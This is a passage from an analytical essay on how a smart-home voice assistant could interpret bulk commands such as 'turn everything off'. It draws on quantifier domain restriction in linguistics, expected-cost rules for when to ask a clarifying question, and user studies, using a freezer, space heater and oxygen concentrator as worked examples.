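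A supporter of literal execution can reply that anyone in the house can already cut off the oxygen at the fuse board, and nobody expects the main switch to check their authority. This is a good reply, but people rarely use the main switch, they have to be there to do it, and the whole house goes dark, so others are likely to notice. A bulk command may be part of someone's nightly routine. The speaker can give it from a train, and the assistant can carry it out after mishearing a request for the wall lights.

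### What exempting devices beforehand assumes

The usual answer to all these cases is that the owner could have exempted the device in advance, by never giving the agent access to it or by putting it on an exclusion list. On this view, if the agent could control the concentrator, the owner had allowed it to, and the agent has no reason to doubt that choice. This argument is fairly convincing when the owner personally chose each device the agent can control.

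The argument is less convincing where the software chooses which devices to include. According to *How to setup Voice control on Aeotec Smart Home Hub*, Google Home automatically adds every controllable device connected to the hub, including new ones as the owner connects them. The guide tells owners to review the devices during set-up and remove any they do not want, but an owner who does this has still made no decision about devices connected later, such as a freezer plug.

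The answer also assumes that owners know what each plug powers and think about bulk commands when they expose a device to the assistant. Many will be thinking about ordinary commands instead. A person may connect the bedroom heater so they can say "turn on the heater" from bed, without considering that "turn everything on" would also turn it on. If owners can exempt a device only by removing it from the assistant, they have to give up the useful command to prevent the dangerous one, as the owner with the sleeping housemates complained.

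Finally, someone has to keep the exemptions up to date, and it may not be the person who needs them. A household member on oxygen may not know that the concentrator is on a smart plug, and may not have access to the app where the owner could exempt it.

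## The case for narrowing the command to what was probably meant

If an agent can work out that a person who says "turn everything off" at bedtime does not mean the freezer, nobody has to remember to exempt the freezer. People rarely use "everything" to mean everything, and on some linguists' accounts the literal reading, not the narrower one, departs from what the speaker said. Both points weigh against the objection that narrowing the command replaces the speaker's words with a guess.

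### How "everything" works in ordinary speech

In *Quantifier Domain Selection and Pseudo-Scope*, the linguist von Fintel (1999) borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. A listener hears "Everybody is having a good time" and knows, for every person who has ever lived, when that person was enjoying themselves. The listener still can't tell whether the sentence is true without knowing when the speaker said it and whether it was about, say, the guests at a party or the audience at a lecture.

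"Everybody", "everything" and "most" are quantifiers, words that specify how many members of a set a sentence is about. That set is the quantifier's domain, and philosophers of language call its unspoken narrowing quantifier domain restriction. The restriction can change from one remark to the next. The philosopher David Lewis, quoted by von Fintel, wrote that restrictions "come and go with the pragmatic wind".

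Linguists disagree about where the restriction comes from. On a pragmatic account, "turn everything off" literally refers to everything there is, and the listener works out that the speaker meant less. Stanley and Szabó (2000), in *On Quantifier Domain Restriction*, survey the possible accounts and reject both this one and the idea that the speaker has left out words, such as "in this room", for the listener to fill in. In their view, the sentence contains a silent variable, like an unpronounced pronoun, that gets its value from context. Von Fintel's doctoral thesis, *Restrictions on Quantifier Domains* (1994), had already proposed a silent variable but attached it to the quantifier ("every"), whereas Stanley and Szabó attach it to the noun ("thing").

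Von Fintel writes the variable as C. In "Every freshman is from out of state", C might be the people taking a particular class, and the sentence is then about everyone who belongs both to C and to the set of freshmen. If D is the set of devices that the owner has exposed to the assistant, "turn everything off" covers the devices that belong to both sets:

scope = C ∩ D

Literal execution ignores C and switches off all of D.

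An agent has to narrow both "turn everything off" and "turn off the lights", whether the variable that restricts what a phrase covers belongs to the quantifier or the noun. The distinction makes no difference for "everything", which contains both, but it could for "the lights", which has no "every". If the variable belongs to the noun, "lights" comes with its own restriction. If it belongs to the quantifier, "the" may need a separate explanation, and von Fintel leaves open whether phrases with "the" involve the same phenomenon.

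The pragmatic account matters more to the argument with literalists. If it is correct, an agent that turns off the freezer at bedtime has done what the person said but not what they meant, whereas if C is part of the sentence, the agent has done neither.

Von Fintel gives a good reason to think C is part of the sentence. Two people are discussing an undergraduate class, and one says that at least three women speak two Romance languages. This is obviously true of women worldwide, so a charitable listener has no need to reinterpret it. Yet the other person can reply that it is false because all the women in the class speak only one language, so the remark was about the class from the start. Von Fintel's examples are mostly statements, not orders to a machine, but the reasoning doesn't seem to depend on that.

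An agent still can't choose whatever set C it likes. It has to find the set that matters in the context. Von Fintel points out that "Everyone is having a good time" does not mean that some group exists in which everyone is having a good time, since one cheerful person would make that true. Likewise, an agent that turns off one lamp has not obeyed "turn everything off", even though everything in the set containing only that lamp is off.

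That set can change within a single request. In an example von Fintel takes from the logician Dag Westerståhl, a speaker talks about Sweden, says that every tennis player looks like Björn Borg, and adds that most people dislike foreign tennis players. The first remark is only about players in Sweden, though the second is about players from elsewhere. Someone who says "turn everything off and lock everything" probably means lamps and screens by the first "everything" and doors by the second, so an agent that decides what the word covers only once per conversation would get one of them wrong.

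The choice of which devices "everything" covers also has to be consistent. If every student is from out of state, it should follow that every freshman is, as long as the context stays the same. Likewise, if "turn everything off" covers the bedroom lamp, then "turn off everything in the bedroom", said at the same moment, should cover it too. Developers could test an agent for this without knowing what any speaker meant.

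### Three occasions for the same words

Linguistics explains why "everything" needs a C, but the listener still has to work out what C is. In the example home, C depends heavily on the occasion. The table gives rough judgements about what a typical speaker would want. It assumes that the film was on in the living room, the garage door is open, and every other device is running.

| Device | Bedtime | Leaving for a holiday | End of a film |
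|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside lamp | Off | Off | Leave |
| Television | Off | Off | Off |
| Space heater | Unclear; some people sleep with it on | Off | Leave |
| Freezer | Leave | Leave, unless it is empty | Leave |
| Aquarium pump | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| Router | Leave | Unclear; the camera may need it | Leave |
| Security camera | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| Garage door | Close | Close | Leave |
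| Oven | Off | Off | Leave; dinner may be in it |
| Oxygen concentrator | Leave | Depends on whether its user is travelling | Leave |

Someone who says "turn everything off" at the end of a film may mean just the television and whatever is connected to it. Someone leaving for a holiday means much more, but whether the agent should turn off the oxygen concentrator depends on who is still at home, which it may not know. Turning it off does no harm if the whole household has gone, but it could kill the person who uses it if they have stayed behind.

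A person who says "turn everything off" almost always wants the freezer and the pump left on, which is a reason to narrow the command rather than carry it out literally. The heater is harder because the speaker sometimes wants it off and sometimes wants it on, and the agent may not know which applies.

### Estimating what the speaker meant

An engineer can treat C as something to estimate. For each device, the agent asks how likely it is that the speaker meant to include it, given the words, the type of device, its room, whether it is on, the time of day and what the household has done before. A television in the room where the speaker is sitting is a likely target. A freezer that has run without interruption for a year is not. One way to do the calculation is to consider each possible occasion in turn:

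P(device meant) = sum over occasions of P(occasion) × P(device meant on that occasion)

Suppose that at 10:45 p.m. a film has just ended and someone on the sofa says "turn everything off". The agent estimates a 60% chance that they are going to bed and a 40% chance that they have only finished with the television. It also estimates that people going to bed mean to include the heater 70% of the time, and that people who have only finished a film mean to include it 10% of the time. The chance that this speaker means to include the heater is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 46%. The same calculation would give close to 100% for the television and close to zero for the freezer.

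An agent that switches off only the devices the speaker more likely than not meant would leave the heater on. It is confident that the speaker meant the television and not the freezer, but it puts the chance that they meant the heater at just under half. Because the heater could start a fire, a better rule would also weigh how bad each mistake would be.

Small errors add up over a bulk command. If errors are independent, an agent that is right about each device 95% of the time handles a ten-device command correctly only about 60% of the time. Real errors would probably cluster, since an agent that mistakes the end of a film for bedtime will be wrong about several devices at once.

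All these estimates depend on knowing what each device is, so smart plugs need descriptive names here too. *Sasha* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of language models in smart homes, suggests names such as "humidifier plug".

Google narrows some commands with fixed rules instead. In its release notes for 2 March 2026, Google (2026) announced that in Gemini for Home, its newer voice assistant, "turn off the kitchen" now affects only lights. A freezer on a kitchen plug should keep running. "Turn off all lights" now stays within the current home, which should help the owners whose commands used to reach other buildings. The same update widened "turn on the lights", which now includes a device named "Table Glow" if the manufacturer's data shows that it is a lamp. Google warns that it writes these notes with help from its Gemini model and that they may need correcting.

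A fixed rule like this is easy to learn and test, but it doesn't adapt to the occasion. A family leaving for two weeks would also want the coffee machine off, but under this rule the command leaves it on.

Speakers can also narrow a command themselves, as in Google's sample command to turn off all the lights except those in the living room. By June 2026, Google was also suggesting that users ask for every pad thai ingredient except peanuts to be added to a shopping list. Von Fintel's *Restrictions on Quantifier Domains* cites an earlier paper that analyses "except" as subtracting things from the quantifier's domain.

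A stated exception is also evidence about the other devices. People don't usually exclude something unless the command would otherwise cover it, so someone who says "turn everything off except the router" probably has a much wider set of devices in mind than someone who just wants the lamps off. The agent should then be less sure that the speaker wants the freezer left on, even though the speaker didn't mention it.

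### Learning a household's habits

An agent that has been in a home for a year could have a good idea of what its residents mean by "everything". It may need one, because people tend to say less as they get used to a listener. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people shorten their descriptions of a thing when they refer to it repeatedly. In a pilot study, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw users of home systems start to omit the room and the operation from their commands. Their paper, *PEC-Home*, presents a test built around this tendency.

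The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write 1,780 dialogues in which a simulated user makes a request four times, each time more vaguely. At first the user might ask for the bedroom air conditioner at 26 degrees from 10 p.m. By the fourth request, the user mentions the air conditioner and asks the assistant to "take care of it" that night. Citing privacy, the researchers did not measure whether real users shorten their commands over months of use, so the test assumes that they do and examines whether models can handle the shorter commands.

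When GPT-4o could search the earlier dialogues, it correctly carried out 93.07% of the full commands and 55.71% of the vaguest ones in simulated households of three people with different preferences. In a second set, where a user's preferences changed with conditions in the home, it got 91.57% of the full commands and 50.70% of the vaguest ones right. Without examples or earlier dialogues, it got only about 1% of the vaguest commands right.

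These percentages are a poor guide to what assistants can do in late 2026. The models were all older, and Shan and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because a home assistant has to respond quickly. The effect of the earlier dialogues is more informative, since even a very capable model needs some record that someone likes the bedroom at 26 degrees to act on that preference. But accuracy on the vaguer commands generally fell when Shan and colleagues filled the memory with irrelevant dialogues.

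The test differs from a bulk command in two ways. Its vaguest requests name the device, so the model only has to work out the action, whereas with "turn everything off" it has to work out which devices the user means. The main score also counts a command as correct if the model does what the user wanted and then does something else. With "turn everything off", that extra action might be stopping the freezer.

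In 2023, King and colleagues tested their own assistant, Sasha, with seven people in a laboratory set up as a home, with lights, curtains, a kettle, a coffee pot, a fan, a speaker, a television and a stand-in for a cleaning robot. The participants acted out parts of their day and made requests in their own words, which a researcher typed in. Across 198 commands, they made about one correction or refinement for every four (a rate of 0.27).

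One participant, pretending to leave home, asked Sasha to make sure everything was off. Sasha replied that all devices were off, but the cleaning robot stayed on. The participant objected, worried that something might go wrong in the empty house. Another participant, who only mentioned leaving for work, was pleased when Sasha started the robot. The two wanted opposite things when leaving home, so an agent that relied on what most people want would have disappointed one of them.

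King and colleagues also asked 20 people to rate GPT-4's plans for 40 vague requests in three imaginary homes. The raters gave the lowest ratings to plans that used an irrelevant device when the home had nothing suitable, and the next lowest to plans that used a device that didn't exist. This suggests people would rather an assistant did nothing than something pointless, which favours leaving doubtful devices alone.

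When the researchers made GPT-4 check first whether the home had anything relevant, the rate at which it acted without a suitable device fell by 15 percentage points, but the rate at which it refused requests it could have fulfilled rose by 4 points. The raters read descriptions of plans for requests such as "make it cozy in here", so their preferences are weak evidence of how they would feel if an assistant left a heater running.

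### The danger of narrowing silently

If an agent narrows a command without telling the speaker, a heater can stay on in a house where everyone believes it is off. In one respect this is worse than having no agent, because the speaker has no reason to check after telling the agent to turn everything off. With ordinary switches, they would walk round before leaving, or at least know that they hadn't.

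Narrowing could miss a heater the speaker forgot about but meant "everything" to cover. A defender of narrowing can answer that the agent should consider the speaker's purpose as well as the devices they had in mind. A person leaving the house wants to prevent a fire and keep their food from spoiling, so the agent should turn off the heater and leave the freezer on. Considering the purpose improves the agent's guess, but the guess can still be wrong. When a film ends close to bedtime, for example, the agent might not know whether the speaker is finished with the TV or going to bed.

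Software changes create a similar risk. Before March 2026, someone may have got used to saying "turn off the kitchen" on the way out, knowing this also turned off a coffee machine on a smart plug. After Google's change, the lights still go off, so the command seems to work, but the coffee machine stays on.

### Acting on the clear cases and naming the rest

The best reply to this objection is that the agent can carry out part of the command and say aloud what it did. At bedtime in the example home, it might say, "The lamp, television and oven are off. The heater is still on." The speaker can then ask for the heater to be turned off or, if they want it on, go to sleep without answering, which is an advantage over an agent that asks a question and waits.

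Sasha's user study includes a small example of this working. When a participant said they were going to bed, Sasha reported that it had turned off the lights and television in the living room and entry. Because the report named the rooms, the participant noticed that the kitchen was missing and told Sasha to turn that light off too. The participant who asked for everything to be off got a false report that all devices were off. They objected because they knew the robot was on, but someone who was really leaving might not have known.

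If the agent reports every night that the freezer, pump, router, camera and concentrator are still on, people will soon stop listening and may miss the heater on the one night it matters. It should mention only devices that the speaker might have expected to go off, starting with any that could cause a fire. It should also name any risky device it switched off. If it has mistaken the concentrator's plug for a fan's, a report of what is still on won't warn the speaker.

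Google's recent changes both help and hinder this kind of report. In March 2026, Google shortened the assistant's spoken replies for alarms, lists and calendar events, so that people hear "Alarm set for 9 AM" instead of a full sentence. An equally short reply to "turn everything off" would leave out the warning that the heater is still running. In April, Google introduced a new version of a setting that keeps the microphone on for a few seconds after a reply. With this on, a person who hears the warning can say "turn that off too" without first saying "Hey Google".

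A spoken report fails if nobody hears it. A person who says "turn everything off" on the way out may be in the car before the agent has finished speaking. Others may be half asleep, hard of hearing or in a noisy room. If the command is part of an automatic routine, the house may be empty. The report can also reach the wrong person, such as a child who gave the command without knowing that the heater is next to the curtains.

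Some mistakes do their damage too quickly for a report to help. A garage door can close on a car in seconds, and telling someone afterwards won't prevent the damage. Partial execution suits devices that take longer to cause harm than a person takes to hear the report and answer. The heater may or may not be one of them, because nobody can predict when a blanket will slip onto it.

If the speaker has left, the agent can send the report to their phone. Google already lets owners set up automatic notifications, for instance when a tablet is not in its dock by 9 p.m. A notification works for someone who looks at their phone on the train, but not for someone who is driving, or who boards a plane and reads three hours later that the heater is on.

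Until someone answers, the agent has to leave each doubtful device on or off. In an empty house, it should probably turn the heater off, even if it thinks there is only a 46% chance that the speaker meant to include it, because the worst likely result is a cold room. It should leave the concentrator on even if it is fairly sure that everyone has left, because someone may still be asleep upstairs.

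## The case for asking first

An agent that acts first and reports afterwards still has to guess about the heater, when it could ask the speaker instead. The speaker knows whether "everything" includes the heater, but even a much better model can't work it out when the wording, the time of day and the household's habits leave it unclear. Asking also answers the main objection to each of the previous two approaches. The owner doesn't lose a freezer full of food because of one imprecise word, and the agent doesn't overrule anyone without their knowledge.

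Asking first can defeat the purpose of a bulk command, which is to save effort. Someone who says "turn everything off" and gets ten questions in reply would have been quicker switching the devices off by hand. Anyone who favours asking therefore needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking.

### What a question has to beat

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, sets out a rule for when software should ask before acting. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that worked alongside Outlook email. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want a calendar appointment. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked them, or drafted the appointment. In a course on interaction design, Professor Mutlu calls these three options Wait, Ask and Act.

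Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is. Acting has two possible outcomes, because the user may or may not have wanted the action. If p is the probability that they wanted it, the expected utility of acting is:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The program calculates the same figure for doing nothing and for asking, then picks the option with the highest figure. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, and asking before a wanted action is slightly worse than just doing it. So doing nothing is best when p is low, acting is best when p is high, and asking may be best in between.

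For a single device in a bulk command, it is simpler to count costs. Let p be the probability that the speaker meant the device, W the cost of wrongly switching it off, L the cost of wrongly leaving it on, and q the cost of a question. If the right choice costs nothing and the speaker answers reliably, the expected costs are:

- switch off: (1 − p)W
- leave on: pL
- ask: q

The agent should ask only if q is the smallest of the three.

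The table applies this to five devices in the example home. All the values of p, W and L are invented. One unit is roughly the nuisance of a lamp in the wrong state, and a question is half as much of a nuisance, so q = 0.5.

| Device | p | W | L | Switch off | Leave on | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside lamp | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.5 | Switch off |
| Space heater | 0.90 | 2 | 500 | 0.2 | 450 | 0.5 | Switch off |
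| Freezer | 0.05 | 200 | 0.2 | 190 | 0.01 | 0.5 | Leave on |
| Security camera | 0.50 | 50 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 0.5 | Ask |
| Oxygen concentrator | 0.02 | 100,000 | 0.5 | 98,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | Leave on |

The heater's L already includes the low probability that a heater left on will start a fire. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire that costs 500,000 gives an L of 500.

Only the camera justifies a question. The concentrator has by far the highest stakes, but the agent should leave it on without asking, because that does almost no harm even if the speaker wanted it off. The stakes are also high for the heater, but the agent should switch it off without asking, because doing so by mistake only leaves someone with a cold room. High stakes justify a question only when both mistakes would be serious and the agent is unsure what the speaker wanted.

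Rearranging the costs gives the range of p in which asking is best:

q/L < p < 1 − q/W

The agent should ask about the camera unless it is almost certain, because asking is the best choice whenever the chance that the speaker meant the camera is between 2.5% and 99%. For the heater, the range is 0.1% to 75%. When a film ended close to bedtime, the agent estimated a 46% chance that the speaker meant the heater, which is well inside that range. Switching the heater off would then have an expected loss of 0.54 × 2, or 1.08, about twice the loss from asking.

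Asking about the freezer is not worthwhile at any value of p, because the loss from wrongly leaving it on is only 0.2, which is less than the loss from asking. In general, a reliable answer reduces the expected loss by at most WL/(W + L), which is less than both W and L. Filling the freezer with expensive food raises W, but the maximum reduction stays at about 0.2.

The exact value of the concentrator's W hardly matters here, though some readers will object to putting a number on a person's life at all. The agent would make the same choice if W were 1, the loss assigned to a wrongly switched lamp, because switching the concentrator off would have an expected loss of 0.98 and leaving it on 0.01. An agent needs precise values only when the expected losses of two options are close.

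The losses also depend on the occasion. If the owner is closing up a holiday flat for the winter, a freezer left running wastes months of electricity, and L might be 20 instead of 0.2. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner meant to include the freezer, but food may still be inside. The expected loss is then 80 for switching it off and 12 for leaving it on, so asking is clearly worthwhile.

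The burden of a question changes too. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption is worse when someone is concentrating on another task, and failing to help is worse when they are in a hurry. If the speaker is half asleep, the burden q might be 5. The agent should still ask about the camera, where the harm from its best guess would be 10, but should switch off the heater it is unsure about without asking. Technology can reduce the burden. When the language model asks a question through Home Assistant, the voice device listens for a reply, so the speaker can simply answer.

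### When the agent's estimates are wrong

The agent has to estimate p, and it may be badly wrong. For the camera this hardly matters, because asking still has the lowest expected loss if the true chance is 10% or 90% instead of 50%. An error matters slightly more for the heater. An agent that believes p is 90% when it is really 60% will switch the heater off, with an expected loss of 0.8, which is slightly worse than the 0.5 for asking. An agent that wrongly thought p was 90% for the concentrator would still leave it running, because switching it off would have an expected loss of 10,000.

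Misidentifying the device is far more dangerous. An agent that mistakes the concentrator's plug for a fan's will assess the risk as if it were a fan and switch it off without asking. Suppose the inventory lists only "Plug 3", and the agent estimates a 99% chance that it powers a fan and a 1% chance that it powers the concentrator. If it powers a fan, there is a 95% chance that the speaker meant to include it, and a mistake either way carries a loss of 1. Switching the plug off has an expected loss of about 980, nearly all of it from the small chance that it powers the concentrator. Leaving it on has an expected loss of 0.94, mainly because the speaker probably wanted the fan off. Asking what is plugged in is the best choice, with an expected loss of about 0.55, including the small risk of misjudging the speaker's wishes afterwards. If the agent remembers the answer, it won't have to ask again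 until someone moves the plug.

An agent with no idea of p can still rule out some questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) values a missing fact without using probabilities. The method finds the plan whose worst case is least bad, then measures how much that plan could lose because the agent doesn't know the fact. For one device that must be either on or off, the result is the smaller of W and L. That gives 0.2 for the freezer, 0.5 for the concentrator, 1 for the lamp, 2 for the heater and 20 for the camera. With q at 0.5, the agent has no reason to ask about the freezer or the concentrator, however little it knows about the speaker. It would ask about the lamp, though, a question that even a rough estimate of p would show to be unnecessary.

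Tang and colleagues tested whether language models can tell which facts matter, using 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles. In one task, a vehicle has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best route. Another vehicle has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't affect the route. Four leading models uncovered facts that changed the best plan 39% to 52% of the time, and facts that didn't change it 32% to 41% of the time. An agent in the example home could make a similar mistake by asking at bedtime, "Is there any food in the freezer?" The question sounds responsible, but the agent should leave the freezer on whatever the answer.

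The value of a question also depends on what the agent already knows. In the vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference on its own, but it changed the best plan when combined with the other facts. Similarly, if the agent knows that the camera can record only over the internet and that the user wants the router off, it gains nothing by asking about the camera.

So far the calculation has assumed that the speaker's answers are reliable. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper about personalized AI agents, includes a theorem for agents that sometimes get wrong answers to their questions. If every mistake causes a loss of 1, the expected loss for an agent that always asks is the loss from asking plus the error rate of the answers. In the home, a wrong answer causes as much loss as the mistake it leads to. If 1% of answers are wrong and the agent obeys them all, asking about the camera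 gives a loss of 0.85, still much less than guessing. Asking about the concentrator gives a loss of about 980, compared with 0.01 for leaving it on.

A question about the concentrator is therefore worse than unnecessary. A sensible agent wouldn't act on a "yes" anyway. With a 2% chance that the speaker meant the machine and a 1% error rate, a "yes" raises that chance to only about 67%, which is nowhere near enough to justify turning it off. If no answer would change what the agent should do, it shouldn't ask. (How often people really answer carelessly is a matter for experiments, and *CAPTURE* offers no evidence on it.)

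The formula also counts no harm from switching off a device that the speaker meant to include. That is reasonable for a lamp, but if someone else in the house depends on the concentrator, switching it off could harm them even if the speaker sincerely says "yes". Horvitz's version can handle this because it allows a low utility for an action that the user wanted. Asking the speaker settles what they meant, but the agent may still need to know who would be harmed and whether those people have agreed.

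### Simpler rules for when to ask

Home Assistant's developers use a much cruder test. At the end of 2025, their default prompt included an instruction to ask for a room before turning on all devices of one type. A complete copy dated 12 December appears in *Assist with "Assist" checked ignores system prompt*, a discussion on the software's forum. In most set-ups, owners can edit only the first few sentences of the prompt.

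The companion rule, which directs generic commands to the speaker's room, was in use in 2026. In *Voice Assistant, Ollama, prompt*, an owner was surprised to find it in a debugging screen, because the owner's own instructions told the model never to assume a room. The owner suspected that the rule was why "all of the lights" sometimes became just the lights in the office, perhaps when the system failed to hear "all". This rule lets the model interpret a vague command without asking, whereas the rule it accompanies has the model ask before carrying out a wide one, so mishearing a single word can change which rule applies.

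The rule makes the model ask about rooms before turning devices on, but not before turning them off, which can do more harm. This is the wrong place for the question if the aim is to reduce expected harm. The model must ask the same question before turning on all the lights as before turning on all the heaters, and it asks nothing before turning on a home's only heater. Still, the rule is easy to follow and probably prevents some families from lighting up the whole house at night.

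Device makers may soon be able to instruct the model to ask before a risky action. Home Assistant's developer documentation describes how the software for a particular product can supply its own tools and a short prompt to the model. The developers of a lock or heater could put the instruction in that prompt, though it would work only if the model followed it.

Researchers who test smart-home agents mostly expect them to ask questions when a command is ambiguous. *SMH-Bench* requires the model to act if it can work out a single target and action, and otherwise to ask for clarification in one sentence. The prompt in *MIST* (2026), a test of spoken smart-home commands, is stricter and requires the model to ask whenever a command is ambiguous. But if the user mentions "the whole house", it requires a separate instruction to every matching device. A model that followed this prompt literally could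 switch off the concentrator without finding the command ambiguous. Neither benchmark's rule depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early method for language models that made the test for ambiguity much more precise. It is designed for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In one example, a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on a kitchen counter, and someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, where the metal one could start a fire.

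KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then scores each option. Because models are often too confident, the researchers first tested theirs on 400 example situations where they knew the right answer. They used the results to set a cut-off just low enough for the right answer to pass as often as the user required, such as 85% of the time, a technique called conformal prediction. In a new situation, the robot acts if only one option passes and asks a person to choose if several do.

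In the kitchen tests, with a target of 85%, the robot using KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. With a simpler way of choosing which options to keep, it needed help in 81% of trials to do equally well. Without any help, its plans were right only 62% of the time. KnowNo still met its target with GPT-3.5, a weak OpenAI model already dated by late 2026, because the robot asked for help more often, in 86% of trials.

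The guarantee depends on people giving the right answer when the robot asks, and on new situations resembling the calibration examples. Those examples might not include an unusual device such as an oxygen concentrator. A bulk command is also hard to fit into a few options, because ten devices allow 1,024 combinations of on and off. A developer could run the method separately for each device, but the agent might then have to ask ten questions.

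A more basic problem for this use is that an 85% success rate counts a mistake with a lamp the same as a mistake with the concentrator. KnowNo would also ask about a television and a camera equally often if the model's confidence was the same for both, even though a mistake with the television would be less trouble than answering the question. Lowering the permitted error rate to protect the concentrator would make the agent ask more often about everything else.

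Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, describe an agent that uses a language model to estimate what the user might want. For each possible question, the agent considers the likely answers and works out how much better its final choice would be on average. It asks the question with the largest gain, provided that gain outweighs the burden of asking, and then repeats the process. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

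One of Dong and colleagues' tests mixed two guessing games. The agent earned 1 point for correctly identifying an animal and 10 for correctly diagnosing a disease from a real doctor-patient conversation. An agent that stops asking at a fixed level of confidence treats both games alike. When each question deducted 0.01 points, the agent that weighed penalties scored 14.14, versus 11.49 for the best fixed confidence level. Across the study's tasks and question penalties, it matched or beat the best fixed level in 18 of 20 comparisons.

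These results support Horvitz's rule over a plain confidence test, though the models tested, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were from 2025. But the researchers chose the values 1 and 10 themselves. In a home, somebody has to decide that a night without oxygen is much worse than a night without television, and the agent has to know which plug powers which device. Other researchers train models to ask better questions, but an agent using such a model would still need those values.

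### One question for several devices

An agent that judges each device separately may ask too few questions. Take the speaker on the sofa, who was 60% likely to be going to bed and otherwise had only finished a film. Suppose four lamps should go off in the first case and stay on in the second, and that each mistake causes 1 unit of annoyance and a question causes 0.5. The best guess for each lamp is to switch it off, which causes 0.4 units on average, so no single lamp justifies a question. But the four guesses together cause 1.6 units on average, so it is better to ask "Are you going to bed?", which settles all four.

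This works because the same fact decides what should happen to every lamp. The question would also help with the oven and the garage door. It would improve the agent's guess about the heater but not settle it, since some people sleep with a heater on. Someone leaving for a holiday could answer "Is anyone staying at home?", which would help the agent decide what to do with the heater, the lights and the router. Questions about the occasion are often better than questions about devices because the speaker can answer them without knowing what the agent controls.

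Bundling devices into one question fails when the speaker wants different things for different devices. If the agent asks "Shall I turn off the camera and the router?", someone who wants only the camera off has to explain, and a quick "yes" may disconnect the whole house. Including a device that is dangerous to turn off in a long list of harmless ones is also risky. If the agent reads out nine sensible items followed by the concentrator, a person who has stopped listening may agree to all ten. The agent should leave the concentrator out of the list because it should not turn that device off in any case.

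An agent can also carry out part of the command and ask about the rest. It can switch off the television at once, leave the freezer and the concentrator running, and ask only about the camera. Horvitz similarly recommends that a program do less, but do it correctly, when it is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose. At home, a person who walks off without answering still gets most of what they asked for.

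The agent should ask its question before it turns off anything needed to answer it. If the voice assistant relies on the internet, turning off the router first may leave the agent unable to process the answer. The agent should also leave the lamp on until the speaker replies if they need the light to reach their phone. *SmartIntent* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026), a system for automating buildings, has the model record whether it needs clarification in the same structured output as its proposed actions. Ordinary software could then hold back a doubtful action until the answer arrives, rather than relying on the model to do so.

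### How to word the question

A question worth asking can still fail because of its wording. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), language models tend to ask generic, safe questions that reveal little, because their training seldom rewards a question for reducing uncertainty. For example, "Could you clarify what you mean?" may not help when a person has just said "everything", because they probably think they were clear.

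The prompt in *MIST* has a better model for ambiguous commands. If "turn on the light" could refer to several lights, the agent must name them and ask which one the user meant, such as the bedroom bulb or the living room one. Listing ten devices this way would be tedious, so after a bulk command the agent should name only those it is unsure about. It should also give their current state. In an example from Home Assistant, an automation detects an open garage door and asks whether to close it, which tells the listener the device, its state and the proposed action.

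The table compares some possible wordings for the example home.

| Wording | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | Names no device; the speaker is sure about the lamps and says yes |
| "Which devices do you mean?" | Makes the speaker recite a list, and they may forget the heater |
| "Turn off all ten devices?" | One yes covers the lamp and the concentrator |
| "Turn off Plug 3?" | The speaker may not know what the plug powers |
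| "Don't you want the camera on?" | Both "yes" and "no" are hard to interpret |
| "Which room?" | Useful for lights, but the kitchen may contain both a lamp and the freezer |
| "Are you going to bed?" | Settles several devices with one short answer |
| "What is plugged into Plug 3?" | Identifies a device that could be dangerous, and the agent can save the answer |
| "The camera is on. Keep it recording tonight?" | Names the device, its state and the choice, and "yes" is the safer answer |

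With the last wording, "yes" keeps the camera on, which matters if people tend to agree without thinking. In the worked example, wrongly switching the camera off has a penalty of 50 and wrongly leaving it on has a penalty of 20, so an automatic "yes" should leave it on. If the agent asked "Turn off the camera?", an automatic "yes" would switch it off. For the doubtful heater, wrongly switching it off is the less harmful mistake, so the better question is "The heater is on. Shall I turn it off?"

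Speech recognition may also confuse short words like "on" and "off" when the microphone is across the room. "Keep recording" and "switch off" are easier to tell apart. Home Assistant's *Ask question on satellite* describes an action that asks a question aloud and matches the reply to a list of possible answers, so the owner can choose answers that sound different. If the reply matches none of them, the agent shouldn't treat it as consent.

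Sometimes the user doesn't reply. LookOut waited longer when it estimated that the user probably wanted help, and longer still if it detected sounds such as "hmm", before it apologised and disappeared. A home agent has to choose even without a reply, because the camera will be on or off all night. It should act on the guess that would do less harm if wrong, which for the camera is to leave it on. It can also state this default in the question, as in "I'll leave the camera on unless you want it off", so that a user who agrees can go to sleep without answering.

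## The case for keeping dangerous devices out of reach

Asking a question protects the oxygen concentrator only if the agent realises it needs to ask. If the agent mistakes the concentrator's plug for a fan's, or hears "wall lights" as "all lights", it will confidently do the wrong thing. On a fourth view, the safety of such a device should not depend on the agent's understanding, so dangerous devices should ignore bulk commands, require separate authorisation, or have no connection to the assistant.

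This argument applies even to an excellent model, which still has to rely on a microphone, an inventory that somebody else wrote and a speaker who may be a child. In a home that gives ten commands a day, an agent that wrongly stopped the oxygen concentrator on one command in 10,000 would do so about once every three years. A barrier outside the model works whatever the model's error rate. It also works when the speaker doesn't know that a person on oxygen is in the house.

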